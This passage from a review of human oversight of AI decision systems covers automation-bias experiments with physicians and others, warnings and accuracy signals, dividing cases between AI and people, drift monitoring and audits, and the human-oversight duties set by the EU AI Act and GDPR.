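The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They must have rejected much of the advice in the last stage, because always following it would have made them wrong every time. But most did not recognise that the system had changed. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

One group of physicians formed a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, this gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not suggest that it helps. Neely adds that 38% of participants were still in training and that the system failed more abruptly than most real ones do.

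The trial conflicts with the earlier experiments less than it seems to. Agudo and colleagues also found that judging first had no clear benefit for the answers people gave after seeing wrong advice. The advantage was in the answers people gave before they saw it.

Task difficulty may explain the contrast with Buçinca's result. Her participants could often find the right ingredient on their own, so forcing gave them a chance to use what they knew instead of following wrong advice. In the last stage of the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw on the screen. A physician who formed a wrong view from these cues and then received the same wrong answer from the AI would have become more confident in the mistake.

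Cognitive forcing also directs attention to the case at hand, but thinking harder about one patient does not reveal whether a system has deteriorated. To notice that, a person must remember the system's answers over many cases and find out which were wrong.

Timing seems to affect how much people defer. Xu, whose team ran the skin-image experiments, told Columbia DBMI that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Deferring less improves decisions only if the person is right often enough when they disagree with the AI. None of these studies varied timing, task difficulty and system reliability together, so the relative importance of the three is still uncertain.

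### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

A warning takes much less effort than an extra step in every case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with the images of invented tissue samples they had used in 2023 to show that people can inherit an AI's bias. As in that study, the AI was always wrong about one kind of image, and people later worked without it.

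In the first experiment, 175 students either read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or received no information about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

| Errors on the kind of image the AI got wrong | With the AI on | After it was off |
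|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

People who read "20% wrong" did best in the first experiment and made significantly fewer errors than uninformed people in the second half of the assisted task. Those who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group. The experiment supports stating the error rate over saying nothing, but provides only weak evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

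The warning may work because mentioning errors prompts people to check the images, whatever error rate they believe the system has. It does not seem to work by making their estimates of that rate more accurate. People given no information had the most accurate average estimate, 22% against a true rate of 16.7%, but made the most errors. People who read "80% correct" estimated a higher rate (35%) than those who read "20% wrong" (27%), yet they made more errors.

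The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but not in the third, where warned people followed the AI's mistake almost as often as unwarned people. Both groups made far more errors than people who worked alone.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced the bias people carried over after the AI was switched off. The third experiment supports this only indirectly. Unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, and warned people did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference on the evenly split images.

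A warning takes seconds to read, and there was little sign that it made people reject good advice. In the third experiment, correct advice seemed to help most with images that had slightly more light cells than dark ones. People without AI misjudged 13% of these images, while people with AI misjudged 5% if they had been warned and 3% if they had not. But the task was too easy to be a strong test, because people had little need for advice on most images. A warning might do more harm in a difficult diagnosis, where a doctor who distrusts a good recommendation is less likely to find the right answer alone.

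### A traffic light for each recommendation

A general warning does not identify which recommendations are wrong. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested signals for individual cases. Its 72 physicians were trained in using AI and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases. As in their earlier trial, Qazi and colleagues put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

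One part of the design was an "anchor", a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, intended to give physicians realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. A control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that a signal can help professionals who face serious errors, though the benefit could be anywhere from small to large. The physicians received the anchor and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

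Nor does the 7.6-point average show the effect on correct advice, because it combines the three sound recommendations with the three flawed ones. Two possibilities fit it equally well:

- The signals had no effect on cases with sound advice and raised scores by about 15 points on cases with flawed advice.
- The signals lowered scores by 5 points on cases with sound advice and raised them by about 20 points on cases with flawed advice.

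If one recommendation in ten were flawed, as might happen with a better system, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.5. A hospital would need separate results for sound and flawed advice to know which effect to expect.

The signal is also advice from AI. If the three models share a mistake with ChatGPT, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, the light may be green when the recommendation is wrong. Physicians who learn to trust the light could check the recommendation less carefully than they would without it. Physicians in the trial reasoned better with the signals, but some of that improvement may reflect the other models' judgement rather than the physicians' own.

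A coloured light takes almost no time to read, but a red one creates more work because the physician must then find out what is wrong with the recommendation. If the light were often red for good advice, physicians would waste that effort and might learn to ignore the light.

### Systems that respond to the person's reasoning

A system can give its own answer and also comment on how the person reached theirs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built such a system from GPT-4 and tested it with 70 US physicians on written cases (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026).

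The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The system then combined their diagnoses in a table showing who had proposed each one, where they agreed, and the evidence for and against each. The physician could discuss the table with the system before giving a final answer. The AI gave its analysis first in one group, and the physician went first in the other.

Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians using it did no better than the AI did by itself. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

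That advantage makes sense when the AI is more accurate than the physicians, because an early anchor helps when it is usually close to the right answer. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the advice, so their trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

Physicians also spent longer on each case when they went first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI went first, though this difference could be due to chance. Excluding six people who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it statistically significant. Neither difference measures how much time the AI added compared with working without it.

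Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's response and fell in 12. Nearly all the drops were one point on a four-point scale. These figures include the harm from changing a good answer, but not how often physicians rejected advice that would have improved a poor one.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician could anchor the AI, even though they had told the system to ignore the physician's answers during its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first, so a simple remedy would be to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's, and to show the physician the AI's analysis only after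 they have submitted their own.

An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement. This is plausible, but the physicians in the earlier trial had less experience with such tools. In that trial, 32% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in this one. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary chatbot or the new system would show how much the comments on their reasoning contributed.

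Criticism also helps only if people act on it, and Penda's clinicians often failed to act on sound alerts.

Sivaraman and colleagues studied decision support that does not have to recommend anything. They designed eight "reasoning cues" for treating sepsis, such as unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done for similar patients. One screen let the physician select a treatment plan and see the patient's predicted risk of needing an additional drug under that plan. In think-aloud sessions with 25 physicians, some cues helped them resolve contradictory evidence or consider alternatives. Physicians valued cues more when the cues added to what they already knew and fitted the decision they were making.

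This approach could suit decisions such as sepsis treatment, where experts disagree and there may be no single right answer to recommend. However, its effects are harder to measure, because without a recommendation researchers cannot count how often physicians accept bad advice or reject good advice. A misleading cue may also influence a physician without any visible disagreement. Researchers would have to compare which treatments physicians choose, how long physicians take and how patients fare, with and without the cues.

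## What should organisations and the law require of human oversight?

Delays, warnings and explanations change how one person handles one recommendation. An organisation that installs a system also has to decide which cases a person sees, how long they have for each, and how to find out if the system gets worse.

### Who should decide which cases?

Some people hold that a person should decide every case that could seriously affect someone. A model uses only the information its developers gave it, while a judge can find out that a defendant missed an earlier court date because they were in hospital. A person can also listen to an objection, explain the decision and answer for it. When many people decide separately, one person's blind spot affects only that person's cases, but a faulty model can repeat its mistake in every office that uses it. People can also avoid being misled by a model's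 error, as the child-welfare workers did when a score was miscalculated.

This position is weakest where the AI is much more accurate than the people, because people who see its advice then usually do worse than the AI would alone. The requirement also achieves little if people approve recommendations without examining them.

Others would let the AI decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to people. To improve on an AI, a person must be right more than half the times they overrule it, which is hard when the AI is nearly always right. Checking those cases also takes time from the difficult ones, where human judgement could help more. If the AI openly decides, nobody takes the blame for an error they had no realistic chance to catch. The main risk is that an AI can be confident and wrong, and its errors may go unnoticed if nobody checks the cases it decides.

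Green (2021) would allow neither arrangement in government until there is evidence that it works. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption, that people are able to do the overseeing. If they are not, the policies do harm by giving the public false reassurance and helping vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green proposes two stages:

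- The agency must justify using an algorithm for this decision at all, and must show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.
- The public must review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency can adopt the algorithm.

The obvious drawback of requiring a trial first is delay. Unaided people make mistakes too, and they can continue without having to show that they decide well. The system tested in a long trial may also be out of date by the time the results appear. But Sweden's breast-screening trial shows that an organisation can test a whole way of working, including the people, before adopting it widely.

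Like the supporters of partial automation, Green accepts mostly automated decisions where a task needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. They still disagree about who must prove that these conditions are met, and when.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji also asks whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help reshape it. This objection applies to all three positions. An inmate denied release gains little from learning that an official considered the case, that the AI was very confident, or that the oversight had passed a test. Green's public review would give citizens a say about the system, but not give the inmate a say in their own case.

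Ji adds that people can usually appeal only after an institution has set the goal. An inmate might be able to correct an error in the record, but not to dispute how heavily a prediction of reoffending should count. Ji argues philosophically and does not test whether involving people improves decisions about them. It might, because they often know facts that neither the official nor the model has. A public office could find out by showing people the information behind their scores and counting the errors they find.

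### How to divide the cases

Anyone who wants the AI to decide some cases needs a way to choose them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the study in which accurate AI advice did not help radiologists.) It has four steps:

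1. The AI gives each case a probability, and the designers calibrate these probabilities against known answers.
2. The designers show people these probabilities and measure how often people are right at each level.
3. They compare this with the AI's own accuracy, which follows from the probability. If the AI gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and answers "true", it will be right 70% of the time. If it gives a 30% chance and answers "false", it will also be right 70% of the time.
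4. They let the AI decide wherever it is more accurate and leave the other cases to people.

The researchers tried this in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The table shows the estimated accuracy at three levels.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right | Who should decide |
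|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

Overall, people were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range.

The designers must also choose how much to tell people about the AI's view. Full disclosure can backfire if people stop looking for evidence when the AI is confident. The same measurements show whether this happens. Suppose the AI's probability is 24% in half the cases and 81% in the other half. The table implies that people will be right about 76% of the time if they see the exact figure and about 63% of the time if they see only the average, 52.5%, so disclosure is much better in this example.

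The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability was convex, so it sagged in the middle. Whenever the curve has this shape, full disclosure is best for the cases that people decide. If people try much less hard when the AI is confident, the curve can lose this shape, and vaguer information may then work better. People in this experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure, but they still benefited from knowing the AI's probability.

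In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The researchers had used the first-stage measurements to predict how accurate each would be.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
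| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so dividing the cases was better than leaving them all to the AI or all to people. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each case to the right party, since showing people the AI's probability on the cases they decided added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's probability, but only 20 seconds when the AI took the cases it was confident about (counting those as zero).

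Agarwal and colleagues also estimated why people did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's information. The radiologists in the earlier study instead gave too little weight to the AI, so an organisation can't assume that measurements from one group of users apply to another.

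When the AI is better, the best division of work leaves fewer decisions to people. The researchers used the first-stage measurements to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone agreed with the database's labels on 86.4% of statements. The best division would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided everything with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers did not test these predictions with new participants. The predictions also rely on imperfect labels. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label.

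The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This was not quite true, because statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people. The error was small here, but it could be larger in a hospital, since a doctor and an AI often examine the same image.

A hospital would also have to account for the fact that missing a cancer does more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 women a 2% chance of cancer. Classifying them all as healthy would be right for 980 of them but would miss 20 cancers. The method can handle this if the designers measure harm instead of accuracy, but someone must first decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer.

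### Checks during everyday use

A division of cases that works at first can stop working when the patients, the software or the staff change, so organisations need to keep checking it after installation.

Airports have long had one such check for security screeners. Software known as threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns that it was a test and whether they passed. Managers get a record of how many of these inserted threats each screener catches. The test images also make threats less rare, which matters because people searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

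A hospital could similarly plant wrong AI recommendations, using past cases with known outcomes so that no current patient is at risk. But assessing one doctor would take many tests. A doctor who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. If one in every 100 cases contained a planted error, the doctor would need 5,000 cases to encounter all 50. Planted errors are therefore better for assessing a department than an individual. They also test only for mistakes that someone thought of planting.

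The evidence that planted errors would improve decisions is indirect. In one experiment, pay and immediate feedback together helped people reject wrong advice on reasoning problems, but the experiment did not test planted errors at work.

Organisations can also audit overrides, the cases in which someone rejected the advice, and Green recommends tracking them. The number of overrides is not very informative by itself, so auditors have to find out whether each one was right. They also need to check some of the advice that people accepted. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor overrules it 30 times, correctly in 20 of them. An audit of the overrides will find 20 good decisions and 10 bad ones but miss the 30 errors that the doctor accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would be expected to include about three of those errors.

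Penda's expert panel carried out a similar audit, reviewing 1,000 alerts, and found how often clinicians had failed to follow good advice. Such audits can reveal a problem, but there is much less evidence that they correct it. They could make matters worse if staff came to feel they would have to defend every override.

Monitoring for drift means checking whether a system's accuracy changes over time. There is a strong case for making this the organisation's job, because few of the physicians in the heart-sound trial noticed even a severe decline. If a hospital checks 100 randomly chosen recommendations a month from a system that is normally 90% accurate, the monthly figure will usually vary between about 84% and 96% by chance alone. A fall to 80% would probably show up within a month or two, but a fall to 88% could go unnoticed for a long time. For many decisions, the right answer also arrives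 late, and screening programmes, for example, may wait two years to learn which cancers they missed.

The evidence for limiting workload is weaker. An official who must review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. In the fake-review experiment, people did worse when they rushed but hardly better when they took longer. More time probably helps only people who have the knowledge and information to use it. The experiment did not test a workload cap in a hospital or public office.

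Regular unaided practice could protect skills, and would show managers how well people work when the system is off. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence on whether such practice is enough. The Japanese and Polish doctors all kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell. No trial has compared different amounts of practice. People could practise on past cases or simulations, which would avoid withholding a useful system from patients but may not reproduce how people work in a busy clinic.

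### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

The Act's main provision on oversight is Article 14. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

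- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or reject or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

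The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, though six months would be too short for an audit of missed cancers. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, which partly answers Ji's objection.

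The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation that wants an AI to decide high-confidence cases on its own must therefore check whether the law allows it, however accurate the AI is.

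Critics cited by Green point out that an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having a person rubber-stamp the output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Adding a person does not exempt a system from the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

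Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them. National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
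| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change in design, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay partly to late technical standards, which are meant to show providers how to comply. They also softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

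### Which duties have evidence behind them?

The experiments give these duties very uneven support.

| Duty | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Assign competent people | Fairly good support. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, though experienced readers still missed cancers the AI had missed. |
| Allow people to reject the output | Necessary if they are to correct errors, but people also reject good advice. |
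| Keep people aware of automation bias | Weak support. Warnings helped in some experiments, but physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. |
| Help people interpret the output | Mixed. Explanations often made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. |
| Enable people to notice faults | Little support if this means individual users. Monitoring by the organisation is more promising. |
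| Have two people confirm a biometric match | Rests on the assumption that they make different mistakes. |

Having two people check a match helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses half of the false matches, together they will miss a quarter if their mistakes are independent, but still half if the same resemblances mislead them both. Requiring them to work separately prevents one from copying the other, but it can't prevent both from finding the same wrong face convincing.

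Awareness of automation bias is also hard to turn into a legal test. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button or that staff attended a course, but neither shows that staff will notice a wrong recommendation when they are busy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with such requirements.

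Regulators could instead ask for evidence that the people who will oversee a system can do it well, which is close to what Green proposes. An organisation would use planted cases or audits to report how many of the system's errors its staff correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly override. It would pass only if the corrections prevented more harm than the mistaken overrides caused. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no such threshold.
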